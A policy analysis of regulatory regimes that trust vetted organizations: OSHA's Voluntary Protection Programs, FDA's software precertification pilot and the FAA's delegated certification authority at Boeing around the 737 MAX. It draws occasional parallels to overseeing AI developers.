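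The audits show that the data were poor, but not how much injuries were underreported. GAO compared sites' annual figures with the rates OSHA's reviewers recorded during their visits for the same periods. The two differed at 35 percent of the sampled sites for which data were available, or about 37 sites. One site had reported a rate of zero when the reviewers found 1.7. GAO did not say how many of the errors favored the site.

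Some of the errors were probably OSHA's own. In 2013 the Inspector General compared the national office's table of injury rates with the annual reports that supplied its figures, and found that the two differed for 55 of 69 sites. Officials said that later corrections explained some of the differences. OSHA was relying on this table when it told Congress that members' injury rates were 52 percent below average.

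On-site reviews are the main safeguard, but a reviewer who recalculates a site's injury rate from its log will not find an injury that nobody entered. Medical records could reveal it, but in almost 80 percent of the cases GAO examined, regional staff began the visit without the written approval they needed to see those records.

This problem would be harder to solve in a trusted-developer regime that relied on AI companies to report their own safety incidents. A company that reports many incidents may be careless, or it may be looking harder for them than its competitors. OSHA can compare a factory with thousands of others in its industry and check its figures against medical records. An AI regulator would have only a few companies to compare and would need access to their internal logs to check their reports.

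### What the exemption costs

The value of an inspection is difficult to measure because inspectors usually go where they expect trouble. Recently inspected workplaces may therefore have more injuries than others, even if the inspections helped. California's safety agency avoided this problem by choosing some of its inspections at random among employers in high-hazard industries. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 of these randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that had been eligible but not chosen.

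The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs than the comparison group. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced employment or sales, or made companies more likely to fail.

Programmed inspections prevent injuries, so a site exempt from them loses some protection, and a more dangerous site loses more. Suppose two plants have 200 workers each. The first has one injury per 100 workers a year, which Williams says is close to the figure for VPP sites, and the second has five. If an inspection cut injuries by 9.4 percent at both, it would prevent about one injury every five years at the first plant and nearly one a year at the second. An inspector with time for only one visit should go to the second plant, which is the basic argument for VPP.

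The argument works only if the program frees up inspectors, and it may not. OSHA staff spend a total of roughly 12 to 20 working days on an initial review. The AFL-CIO calculates that OSHA would need 185 years to inspect every workplace once with its 2024 resources. Programmed inspections concentrate on dangerous industries, so a chemical plant could expect one much sooner. But for many members, the reviews probably take more staff time than the inspections they replace. GAO warned in 2009 that the program's growth was reducing the resources available for checking other workplaces.

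A team of safety specialists should still visit each Star site every three to five years, which is more attention than most workplaces get. The California study compared inspections with no inspections, so it does not show whether a friendly, scheduled review would prevent as many injuries as a visit from an inspector who can issue fines.

Injury rates are also a poor measure of the risk of rare disasters. In 2021 about a quarter of the non-construction sites in the federal program, 302 of 1,232, came under OSHA's special rules for highly hazardous chemicals. A plant can have few cuts and falls for years and still be at risk of an explosion. OSHA's reviewers must therefore examine process safety at plants that come under these rules, but a plant could deteriorate considerably in the years between visits.

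USW describes two deaths at member sites that it believes programmed inspections could have prevented. An apprentice electrician was electrocuted while servicing an air conditioner, and another worker died in a flash fire involving combustible dust. OSHA terminated the second site's membership. Both accidents involved hazards that inspectors look for, though nobody can know whether an inspector would have arrived in time or noticed them.

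### Whether the program prevents injuries

The program's defenders mainly cite its members' injury rates. According to OSHA figures Williams gave Congress, non-construction members in the federal program had rates 53 percent below their industries' averages in 2021. OSHA compared their actual injuries with the number expected at the industry rate and estimated that they had "avoided" 4,035 injuries that year.

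This calculation doesn't correct for selection, since OSHA generally grants Star status only to sites with below-average injury rates. The sites also report the figures themselves. A better test would compare changes at new members with changes at similar non-members, as the study of English foundation trusts did. GAO found in 2009 that OSHA had made no such comparison, and no controlled study of the program appears to have been published since. The AFL-CIO says nobody has ever evaluated the program independently.

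Some evidence comes from people who work at member sites. Supporters told GAO that the program had improved cooperation between workers, managers and OSHA, and that at one site it had led managers to fix several hazards workers had been complaining about for years. Williams reports that nearly 500 local unions have signed VPP agreements, including 45 United Steelworkers (USW) locals. USW confirms that some of its locals credit the program with making employers take safety more seriously.

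Others told the union that the program made no difference or did harm. At one Star site, a union representative pointed out that the instructions for shutting off a machine's power before maintenance left out how much energy the machine used. The manager replied that the site did not need to change them because it had Star status. Another employer went from the VPP list to OSHA's list of severe violators. These accounts show that the program can help or hurt at a particular site, but not which happens more often.

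### H.R. 2844 and the 2026 manual

VPP has lasted partly because it has organized supporters. Its members have their own association, and their employees help run the program. But OSHA can end the program at any time, and the National Law Review notes repeated proposals over the past decade to eliminate or restrict it.

A bill in Congress, the *Michael Enzi Voluntary Protection Program Act of 2025* (H.R. 2844), would make the program permanent. Representatives Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, and Mike Thompson, a California Democrat, introduced it in April 2025. The Education and Workforce Committee approved it 19 to 16 that September. Bloomberg Government's *Safety Assistance Program, Retirement Oversight Advance in House* (2025) reports that only Republicans supported it in the committee vote. The committee reported the bill to the full House on March 3, 2026. Bill Sponsor, a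 site that tracks legislation, lists no floor vote.

The committee worked from the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 2844* (2025), which would turn several of OSHA's choices into legal requirements.

- Member sites would be exempt from programmed inspections by law.
- OSHA could not issue citations for violations that it found during a VPP evaluation. The site would have 90 days to correct serious hazards, or longer if that was not feasible.
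- OSHA would have to spend at least 5 percent of its funds on the program and could not charge members a fee.

Five percent of OSHA's 2025 budget of $623 million would be about $31 million. Williams told a hearing that the program now gets less than 1 percent, Safety+Health's *Amid push to deregulate OSHA and cut budgets, lawmakers debate compliance assistance* reports. Supporters see the money as a way to expand a program that works. The AFL-CIO objects that the money would come out of enforcement. It also argues that a fixed exemption would stop OSHA from sending inspectors to member sites when new hazards appear in their industry. It wants local unions to have a say in whether a site joins or stays, which the bill does not require.

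The substitute repeats GAO's three 2009 recommendations almost word for word. It would require OSHA to document its response to deaths, enforce the program's rules across its regions and develop performance measures. It would not require OSHA to compare members with similar non-members, so Congress could make the program permanent without learning whether it prevents injuries.

OSHA's *Voluntary Protection Programs Policies and Procedures Manual* (2026), which took effect on June 16, replaced the program's four required elements with seven. The new list separates worker participation from management leadership and adds program evaluation and coordination with contractors, as Safety+Health's *OSHA updates VPP policy on safety and health management systems* explains. The members' association welcomed the change, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *VPPPA Endorses OSHA Changes to Voluntary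 Protection Programs* (2026).

The manual also creates two honors. According to IHMM, a body that certifies hazardous-materials professionals, VPP Elite is for sites that have held Star status for at least 15 years in a row and meet other criteria, and VPP Emeritus is for participants with at least 25 years in the program. Long membership is a weak sign of good safety when sites with high injury rates can stay in the program for years.

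### Answers to the six questions

1. **What does the entry test measure, and against whom?** It measures injury rates against the industry's national average, and it appraises the site's safety management against a fixed list of elements. OSHA visits the site before admitting it.

2. **What oversight does OSHA give up?** It gives up programmed inspections. Members do not gain any power to approve their own work or any exemption from safety standards.

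3. **What baseline oversight remains?** OSHA still inspects after deaths, serious injuries and complaints. This depends on someone reporting the problem, and contract workers' deaths were a weak point in 2017.

4. **Who checks members afterward, and with whose data?** Members report their own injury rates and evaluate themselves every year. OSHA staff and volunteers from other members return every three to five years for Star sites, although in 2012 at least 7 percent of participants were more than six months overdue for a review.

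5. **What triggers removal, and does it happen?** A persistently high injury rate or a failed safety system can lead OSHA to request withdrawal or terminate membership. It does happen, but slowly. Of the 79 sites in the 2013 audit with serious citations, 22 had left or were about to. OSHA has responded more consistently to reported deaths since then.

6. **Does the law authorize it?** OSHA (2009) bases the program on general provisions in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. No statute specifically requires it, so OSHA could end it without Congress. H.R. 2844 would change that.

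## FDA's software precertification pilot, 2017 to 2022

FDA's Software Precertification Pilot Program, or Pre-Cert, explored letting trusted companies sell some medical software that the agency had not reviewed. This was a larger concession than those of EPA and OSHA, which had excused trusted sites from some inspections. The pilot covered software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device, such as an app that looks for signs of a disease.

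FDA launched the pilot in July 2017 and chose nine companies from more than 100 applicants. Pharmaceutical Executive lists them as Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The pilot ended in September 2022, and FDA never precertified any of them.

### Why FDA wanted to assess the software maker

FDA normally reviews medical devices one product at a time, under a legal framework that dates from 1976 and sorts devices into three classes by risk. Many of the lowest-risk devices need no review before they go on sale, and the riskiest need full approval. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to submit an application, known as a 510(k), showing that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the maker later changes the device significantly, it may have to apply again.

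This system suits hardware better than software. FDA's detailed plan for the program, *Software Precertification Program* (2019), explains that hardware makers change their products every few months or years, while software developers do so every few weeks or months. Review can delay software fixes as well as new features.

FDA's reviewers also read much of the same material repeatedly. Part of an application to market software describes how the company works, such as how it tracks defects or tests new code, and this may hardly change from one product to the next. Officials thought they could check it once and reuse the result.

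FDA's *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), the final report on the pilot, lists three premises behind the plan:

- Good development processes, consistently applied, lead to safe and effective software.
- Some of the information in applications describes those processes and applies to all of a company's products.
- Making sure that a company keeps following its processes can be more efficient than reviewing them again for every product.

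The first premise is only partly true, because a company can work carefully and still make a product that misses a disease. The second premise is easy to accept.

### The four planned steps

The plan began with an appraisal of the company as an organization, which FDA called an "excellence appraisal." A team would spend two to five days with the company, talking to clinical and technical staff and examining how the company had developed a sample of its products. The team would look for evidence of product quality, patient safety, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a "proactive culture." The company would propose its own performance indicators, such as the number of old bugs that return after an update. It would also choose which parts of its organization to include, so a large company could put forward a single business unit.

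A company that did well would reach Level 1 if it had a limited track record, or Level 2 if it had already marketed and maintained products successfully.

Next, the company would determine whether each product needed FDA review, based on the company's level and the product's risk, and FDA would check that determination. FDA took its four risk categories from an international group of regulators, which had based them on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the software influences care.

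| Risk type | Example | Review of a new product | Review of a major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Diagnoses a critical condition | Both levels | Both levels |
| III | Diagnoses a serious condition | Both levels | Level 1 only |
| II | Diagnoses a non-serious condition | Level 1 only | None |
| I | Gives information about a serious or non-serious condition | None | None |

Under the plan, companies at either level could have made minor changes without review. Level 2 companies, the more experienced ones, could also have made a major change to software that diagnoses a serious disease without showing it to FDA first.

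Products that still needed review would get a shorter one. The company would submit clinical data, test results, a hazard analysis, a description of likely cyberattacks, the labeling, and other facts about the product. It would leave out documents that mainly showed orderly development, since the appraisal would have covered that.

Finally, the company would monitor the product in use and share the results with FDA. It would track health outcomes, users' experience, and the software's accuracy, reliability and security. In FDA's example, a company whose software detects disease in medical scans would record how often radiologists disagreed with the software's positive findings, and a rising rate could help it find a defect. This would catch false alarms but not a tumor that both the software and the radiologist missed, which is often the more dangerous error. FDA also planned to look at trends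 and summaries instead of raw data, so it would have depended on the company to choose and calculate the right figures.

### How FDA tested the plan

According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues a 2019 Test Plan for Software Precertification*, FDA designed its 2019 tests mainly to learn whether an appraisal and a streamlined review would together give reviewers as good a basis for judging safety and effectiveness as the ordinary process.

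FDA started with applications it had already reviewed. According to its mid-2019 update, staff wrote a mock appraisal summary based on their visits to pilot companies and public comments. They then extracted the product-specific parts of the past applications and gave both to experienced reviewers. The reviewers generally said they could reach a decision with this material, and FDA concluded the approach was feasible.

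This was weak evidence because the summary was not a real appraisal of the company behind each application, and a reviewer who feels able to decide may still decide wrongly. FDA's update also did not give the number of applications or how often the mock decisions matched the original ones.

The final report adds that reviewers could work with either a one-line statement that a company was precertified or a detailed account of its appraisal. Medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered, especially for reviewers who had never seen an appraisal. Lenz (2022), in *FDA's Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?*, points out that writing the detailed account could take as much work as preparing the documents it was meant to replace. The one-line statement would save work, but the reviewer would have to trust the appraisers completely.

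FDA then moved on to new applications from companies that volunteered. A team whose expertise included software, clinical practice, product review, compliance and business operations appraised each company over three or four days. During the pandemic FDA tried doing more of this work remotely and considered it a workable alternative. Staff assembled mock packages from the appraisals and the companies' applications, then compared reviews of these packages with ordinary reviews. Only the ordinary reviews determined whether a product could go on sale, so the experiment put no patients at risk.

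The results were less encouraging than those of the first test. FDA's *Developing the Software Precertification Program* (2020) explains that the agency withheld parts of the usual software documentation from reviewers. The amount they needed to reach a comparable result varied, but they could not do so without the documents that connected a product's intended use with its clinical evaluation and performance.

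### Appraisals without fixed criteria

FDA began the appraisals without fixed criteria because it did not want to constrain their design too early. This was reasonable for an experiment, but it made the findings too general to support regulatory decisions. FDA concluded that any future program would have to define in advance what it measured and train dedicated teams to measure it consistently.

The agency also looked for indicators that it could use for every company. It collected about 250 from the companies, public comments and published research, and sorted them into nine categories: complaints, data quality, defects, use of the device, retesting after changes, releases, withdrawal of faulty releases, services and security. Many overlapped because companies used different words and formulas for similar things.

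Some of the measures would have been misleading for comparing companies. One of FDA's examples, the "deployment failure rate," is the number of software releases that fail in a 30-day period. Suppose one company releases an update every day and another releases one a month, and 10 percent of each company's releases fail. The first would have about three failures a month and the second about one every ten months. The first would look 30 times worse even though its releases were just as reliable.

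FDA still learned more from indicators that a process worked over time than from written procedures. It considered companies that could show they followed their procedures less mature than those that could point to a specific occasion when an indicator had led them to improve a product. An appraiser could ask a frontier AI developer for the same kind of evidence, such as a case in which it delayed a model's release because of a test result.

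### What an appraisal of the company cannot show

The pilot's most important finding was that a company's good practice could replace only part of a product review. The 2019 plan had already separated facts about a company from facts about its products.

| Subject | What FDA can learn about the company | What it still needs to know about the product |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | How the company looks for weaknesses and issues updates | Which attacks threaten this product and whether its defenses keep patients safe |
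| Hazards | How the company manages risk | What could go wrong when people use this product |
| Requirements | How the company finds out what users need | What this product has to do |
| Clinical evidence | Whether it has qualified staff and sound methods | Whether this product gives correct answers for its intended patients |

Clinical performance has to be assessed for each product because it depends on the algorithm, the disease and the patients. Suppose an app detects 90 percent of cases of a heart condition and flags 5 percent of people who don't have it. In a clinic where 2,000 of 10,000 patients have the condition, it will give 1,800 correct alarms and 400 false ones. If the company offers the same app to 10,000 members of the public, of whom 100 have the condition, it will give 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Most of the alarms are now false, even though the company's staff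 and procedures haven't changed. FDA could learn from an appraisal of the company whether it usually checks for this problem, but would have to look at the product's data to know whether the app was good enough for the people who would use it.

Assessing cybersecurity requires a more even mix of evidence about the company and evidence about the product. In one of FDA's examples, an outside researcher tells a company that its product has an open communication port that an attacker might exploit. The company assesses the risk, releases a fix and searches for similar flaws. Its quick response is evidence of good security practice, but the product already had the flaw when it went on sale, and only examining the product could have found it then.

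In its final report, FDA concluded that organizational appraisals could not replace device-specific clinical and cybersecurity reviews for all moderate-risk devices. It considered these reviews especially valuable for higher-risk and novel devices. This leaves open whether an appraisal might be enough for some moderate-risk devices, but FDA had not yet worked out how to identify even low-risk devices for which an appraisal alone would be enough. The pilot therefore did not support the plan's boldest proposal, that experienced companies could skip review of some moderate-risk products.

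FDA still thought appraisals could make reviews shorter. Reviewers could rely on them for information about development processes and concentrate on clinical data, cybersecurity and other facts about the device. But the time saved might be modest, because FDA had predicted in 2019 that the amount and complexity of clinical data would determine how long a review took, and an appraisal reduces neither.

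A similar division limits entity-based regulation of AI developers, since a company's careful testing procedures do not reveal what its next model can do.

### The lack of legal authority

FDA knew from the start that it might lack the authority to run the full program, and said so in its 2019 plan. Congress had required makers of many devices to apply for permission before selling them, and FDA could not waive that requirement just because it trusted a company.

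In 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith wrote to FDA to object that it was exceeding its powers. Silverman, a former head of FDA's device compliance office, describes the letter in an opinion article, *Digital Health Precertification*, and says the agency responded by tying the pilot to an existing legal pathway. Citeline's *US FDA's Software Pre-Cert Program* reports that at least one medical technology group also thought FDA needed approval from Congress.

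The pathway was De Novo classification, which is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. A companion legal paper, also titled *Software Precertification Program* (2019), explains how FDA hoped to use it. The agency would keep the results of a company's appraisal on file, and the company would submit a shorter application that referred to them. FDA would still receive everything the law required, but at different times. This could have reduced repeated paperwork, but it exempted no company from review.

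Limiting the pilot to De Novo applications also left FDA with very few devices to study, because only nine companies were in the pilot and most new software is not the first of its kind. When FDA approves a De Novo application, it creates a new category of device and can set special requirements that also apply to anyone who later sells an equivalent product. If FDA had written parts of its appraisal into those requirements, companies that had never joined the pilot would have had to follow experimental rules.

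The limit of nine participants also had a legal explanation. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs approval from the White House Office of Management and Budget before it collects identical information from ten or more people or companies. FDA cites this rule in its final report when it gives the number of participants. FDA could have run a larger pilot, but it would have needed that approval.

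FDA also had no power to make participants provide more information than the law already required. Participants volunteered a good deal, but in different forms, and the agency struggled to develop a consistent method from it. A company could have withheld anything that made it look bad.

FDA concluded in its final report that the program was "not practical to implement under our current statutory and regulatory authorities" and that a new approach would need legislation. It repeats the need for legislation on its web page about the pilot, *Digital Health Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program*. Lenz observes that FDA did not specify what the new law should contain. Bradley Merrill Thompson, a lawyer who had warned FDA about its powers for years, worried that the agency wanted too much discretion. He told Al-Faruque (2022), in *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in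 report*, that FDA had wasted time and money on a program it should have known it could not carry out.

### Whether FDA ever properly tested the idea

Silverman thinks precertification deserves another try. He blames the pilot's disappointing results on FDA's limited authority and its failure to involve Congress, and argues that constantly changing software still needs a new kind of regulation.

The pilot did not test the full program. FDA's *Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program Frequently Asked Questions* describes the program as still in its "build phase" and not authorizing any products. No company sold an unreviewed product as a precertified member, so nobody could find out whether such products were safe. FDA had also selected the nine participants from more than 100 applicants, so it could not have learned much about how well an appraisal identifies bad companies, even if it had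 scored them all.

With a new statute, FDA could fix the criteria in advance, require companies to provide the same data, and follow enough products to see whether high scores predicted fewer problems. It might then find a group of low-risk products that it could safely exempt, a possibility the pilot does not rule out.

But more legal power would not have removed the need for clinical and cybersecurity reviews, because FDA's reviewers needed evidence about the product even when they had information about the company. Even if a larger trial showed that good companies have fewer failures on average, it could not show whether a particular new product works. That is a good reason to keep individually reviewing products that can do serious harm.

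Thompson raised a different objection, that appraisals favor established companies with plenty of records. FDA had created Level 1 partly for newcomers, but a startup would still have had less evidence to offer and faced more reviews.

### Predetermined change control plans

FDA now handles frequent software updates mainly through predetermined change control plans, each covering a single device. A company describes the changes it expects to make, and FDA reviews them together with the original product. The company can then make the authorized changes without submitting a new application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024).

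A plan has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, summarizes.

1. **The planned changes.** The company describes what it intends to modify.
2. **The method.** It explains how it will develop, test and introduce each change.
3. **The impact assessment.** It assesses how the changes could affect the device.

The maker of a heart-monitoring app, for example, might plan to retrain its algorithm on new recordings twice a year. The plan could let the company release a new version only if that version detected at least 95 percent of the cases in a fixed set of test recordings. If the company wanted the app to detect a different disease, it would need to go back to FDA.

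Pre-Cert would have let a trusted company decide on many changes on its own. A change control plan gives the company less freedom, but FDA knows what the company may change and which test the new version must pass. Such a plan also works equally well for a startup and for Apple. Its main weakness is that a company can only plan for changes it can foresee.

Thompson had recommended this approach in 2022, saying FDA could largely do it under existing law, and the agency had already approved some products on that basis. That December, Congress gave FDA explicit authority for such plans by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. FDA published draft guidance for AI devices in April 2023 and a final version in December 2024. Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, found few differences between them, except that the final version covers AI in general and not just machine learning.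 King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* notes that in August 2024 FDA also proposed similar plans for devices without AI.

FDA issued the current version of its guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. Companies can include a plan in a 510(k), a De Novo request or an application for full approval, according to *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025).

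Generative AI may be harder to fit into this system because it can produce so many different outputs that a company may struggle to specify and test the effects of a change. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to assess their risks, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterward (FDA, 2026). Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027.

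FDA has returned to the idea of trading early review for later monitoring. In July 2026 it announced the first participant in a pilot called Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes, or TEMPO (FDA, 2026). The participant is Dexcom (Reuter, 2026, *FDA names Dexcom as first participant in digital health pilot*). The agency will exempt selected devices from certain requirements that normally apply before sale, while their manufacturers collect data on real patients through Medicare. Unlike precertification, the exemption will not extend to a company's future products.

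### Answers to the six questions

1. **What did the entry test measure, and against whom?** It was meant to measure how well a company developed and maintained software. FDA had no fixed standard to apply, and companies proposed their own indicators, so it could not reliably compare them with one another.

2. **What oversight did FDA give up?** It gave up none during the pilot. The full program would have ended review of some low- and moderate-risk products and of many changes to riskier ones.

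3. **What baseline oversight remained?** All of it remained during the pilot. Under the full program, companies would still have had to report injuries and malfunctions and meet the same legal standards of safety and effectiveness. FDA would still have reviewed new products in the two highest risk types.

4. **Who would have checked members afterward, and with whose data?** FDA planned to collect summaries of companies' own indicators, perhaps every quarter, and to keep individual results confidential. It also hoped to accredit outside organizations to carry out appraisals.

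5. **What would have triggered removal, and did it happen?** Nobody gained precertified status, so nobody could lose it. FDA listed events that might lead to a new appraisal, including recurring safety problems, a merger, a major reorganization and repeated failures in streamlined review. FDA Law Blog's *Updates to FDA's Software Pre-Certification Program* pointed out that the plan did not explain how bad findings from an ordinary FDA inspection would affect a company's status.

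6. **Did the law authorize it?** It allowed FDA to run voluntary appraisals and mock reviews, but not the full program. FDA spent five years developing a program that it could not put into effect without Congress.

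## Boeing's delegated authority to certify its own aircraft

FDA never went as far as letting companies decide for themselves which products were safe to sell, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let aircraft makers do part of this for decades. At Boeing, the largest US maker of airliners, company employees check designs and finished planes on the agency's behalf. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. FAA took away some of Boeing's authority, then returned it in steps that ended in July 2026.

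### How FAA delegates its work

A new airliner needs two main approvals. The FAA issues a type certificate when it accepts that the design meets the agency's standards. Each plane built to that design then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms the plane is safe to operate. Under delegated authority, company staff can make many of the findings behind a type certificate and can issue airworthiness certificates.

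Congress first allowed delegation in the 1920s, according to the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*. The present system, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005, and Boeing received its authorization in 2009. A company must have enough facilities, staff and experience to do the work, and must follow an approved procedures manual. It must also give its delegated staff enough authority and protect them from interference and conflicting duties.

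When Boeing employees do the FAA's work, they are legally distinct from the company and must act independently of it. But Boeing appoints, pays and supervises them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, puts their number at about 1,500 and calls them authorized representatives.

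The FAA used to rely more on engineers it appointed individually, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing managers and advisers pass information between the representatives and the FAA's experts. This saves the FAA time, but the agency hears less from the people doing its work. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the Seattle Times that engineers once expected to lose their livelihoods if they did not decide as the FAA would, and that this check had disappeared.

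The FAA cannot easily do without company staff. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft. If every activity took equal effort, the FAA would have to do about 17 times as much to replace them. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 employees, including 24 engineers, only six of them senior. That was roughly one engineer for every 62 company representatives. Manufacturers also know their own products better than any outsider. The FAA planned to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep its own experts for anything new or critical to safety.

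### What FAA delegated on the 737 MAX

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to make the MAX feel like the older planes. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one. In both crashes, false readings triggered MCAS repeatedly until the pilots lost control.

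The House committee found that FAA had originally delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification plans to Boeing. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. Two safety analyses covered MCAS, one of the tail controls and one of the flight computer, and FAA at first kept approval of both. It delegated approval of the first to Boeing in December 2016. In January 2017 it rejected a draft of the second because some information needed correcting, but at the same time authorized Boeing to approve the corrected version. FAA certified the plane that March.

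In March 2016, Boeing changed its MCAS software so that it could move the tail surface by up to 2.5 degrees at a time instead of 0.6 and activate at lower speeds. A few hours after Boeing's managers approved the change, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the change. The committee could not establish whether the pilot knew about it.

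Boeing's representatives were aware of several other problems or took part in decisions about them.

| Date | What the representatives knew or did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | One approved a plan to describe MCAS outside Boeing as an addition to an existing system | Boeing avoided drawing attention to a new function |
| 2015 | One asked whether a single faulty sensor could mislead MCAS | Colleagues largely dismissed the concern |
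| 2015 to 2018 | Several knew that a test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing did not tell FAA |
| 2016 | One questioned the effect of repeated activation on pilots | Boeing made minor adjustments and did not tell FAA of the concern |
| 2017 | One knew that a required warning about conflicting sensor readings did not work on most MAX planes | Boeing kept delivering them without telling FAA |

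Boeing had a commercial reason for the 2013 plan. It wanted pilots of the older 737 to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, and its employees worried that a new function would have a "greater certification and training impact."

The FAA had some information about the wider operating range of MCAS. Boeing told the committee that it had informed regulators of the change several times, and FAA staff saw the new version in flight tests. But the information was spread across different FAA offices, and Boeing did not update its certification plans to describe the change. The certification process produced 88 papers on particular issues with the plane, and none specifically addressed MCAS.

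The representatives did not necessarily break any rule by staying silent, because they had no general duty to report their concerns to FAA. After the first crash, FAA staff drafted a review that found gaps in what Boeing had told them but no "noncompliances." In 2021, the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits FAA, likewise found that FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process. It also found that FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

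### Pressure on delegated staff

In a November 2016 Boeing survey, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived potential "undue pressure," and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Two senior managers of the MAX program told the House committee that they knew of the survey but did not consider pressure a significant problem. The committee concluded that the representatives could not act independently of the company. The inspector general agreed that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure enough independence. HSToday reports that Boeing agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two enforcement cases that included allegations of pressure or interference.

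However, pressure may not explain the failures with MCAS. In the cases in the table, the committee mostly describes colleagues explaining concerns away, or representatives seeing no requirement to tell FAA. An engineer who shares a team's assumptions can miss a danger even when no manager is threatening them. Protection from retaliation would help engineers who wanted to speak up, but a duty to report certain test results would also have applied to those who saw no reason to.

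FAA staff felt pressure too. In a survey of the agency's safety employees, 56 percent of respondents in the certification service thought that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the employees surveyed responded, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to respond. But the committee also found two cases in which FAA managers had overruled their technical experts in Boeing's favor, one over the MAX's rudder cables and the other over the 787's lightning protection.

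Delegation can also weaken the expertise that FAA needs to supervise it. An international technical review panel, which FAA commissioned after the crashes, thought the agency's engineers might have lacked the insight to assess parts of the MAX because they had been too little involved. In February 2017, a month before the plane's certification, FAA's unions had argued that audits after certification would probably miss unsafe features that FAA engineers could have caught earlier.

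### The case for delegation

The same international review concluded that the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety" if the FAA is sufficiently involved, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*. Other countries' regulators also delegate work to manufacturers.

Defenders of delegation can point to an exceptional safety record. In August 2018, the FAA calculated that US commercial aviation deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95 percent in 20 years. From 2010 to 2018, US airlines had one passenger death in roughly 90 million flights.

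This shows that flying can be very safe under extensive delegation, but not that delegation made it safer. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control could all have contributed. The FAA did not fully introduce ODA until 2009, so about half of the 20-year improvement came under earlier arrangements. The figures for US airlines also leave out both MAX crashes, which involved Indonesian and Ethiopian carriers.

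The MAX provides a stronger argument for using company experts. Boeing's representatives asked the right questions, about a single faulty sensor and about repeated activation, which FAA's small staff might not have thought of. The company's experts were useful for finding the danger, but FAA had no reliable way to hear about it.

### The 2020 reforms

Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to give the FAA safety-critical information about their designs, including systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must review a company's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates findings on critical design features. It must also approve each company employee who does delegated work, and the act prohibits interference with that work. These provisions address the main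 failures with MCAS more directly than a general demand for a better safety culture would.

The act also required an expert panel to review Boeing's safety management. The panel first met in March 2023, more than two years after the act passed, and finished in February 2024. Its members read over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, examined seven surveys and took part in more than 250 interviews with Boeing and FAA staff. By then Boeing had separated the management of its delegated staff from its design engineers and appointed an ombudsperson to help the delegated staff.

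The FAA's expert panel found that these changes had reduced the opportunities for interference and retaliation but had not removed them. Managers could still punish representatives through salary decisions or furlough rankings. Some employees also questioned whether Boeing's reporting systems would protect them. Boeing's lawyers had briefed some interviewees beforehand, which could have made them more guarded, so the panel may have understated the problem.

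### How FAA withdrew and returned Boeing's powers

Boeing kept its overall authorization throughout. The FAA withdrew only the company's power to issue airworthiness certificates for two models. The table combines dates from FAA (2025), FAA (2026) and Shepardson's *FAA restores Boeing authority to certify 737 MAX, 787 planes* (2026).

| Date | FAA's action |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX |
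| 2022 | Did the same for the 787 because of production problems |
| After January 2024 | Limited MAX production to 38 planes a month, after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight |
| June 1, 2025 | Renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years |
| September 29, 2025 | Let Boeing issue certificates for some MAX and 787 planes, in alternate weeks |
| July 20, 2026 | Returned the full power for both models |

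The FAA also raised Boeing's production limit to 42 planes a month in 2025 and 47 in 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*; Shepardson).

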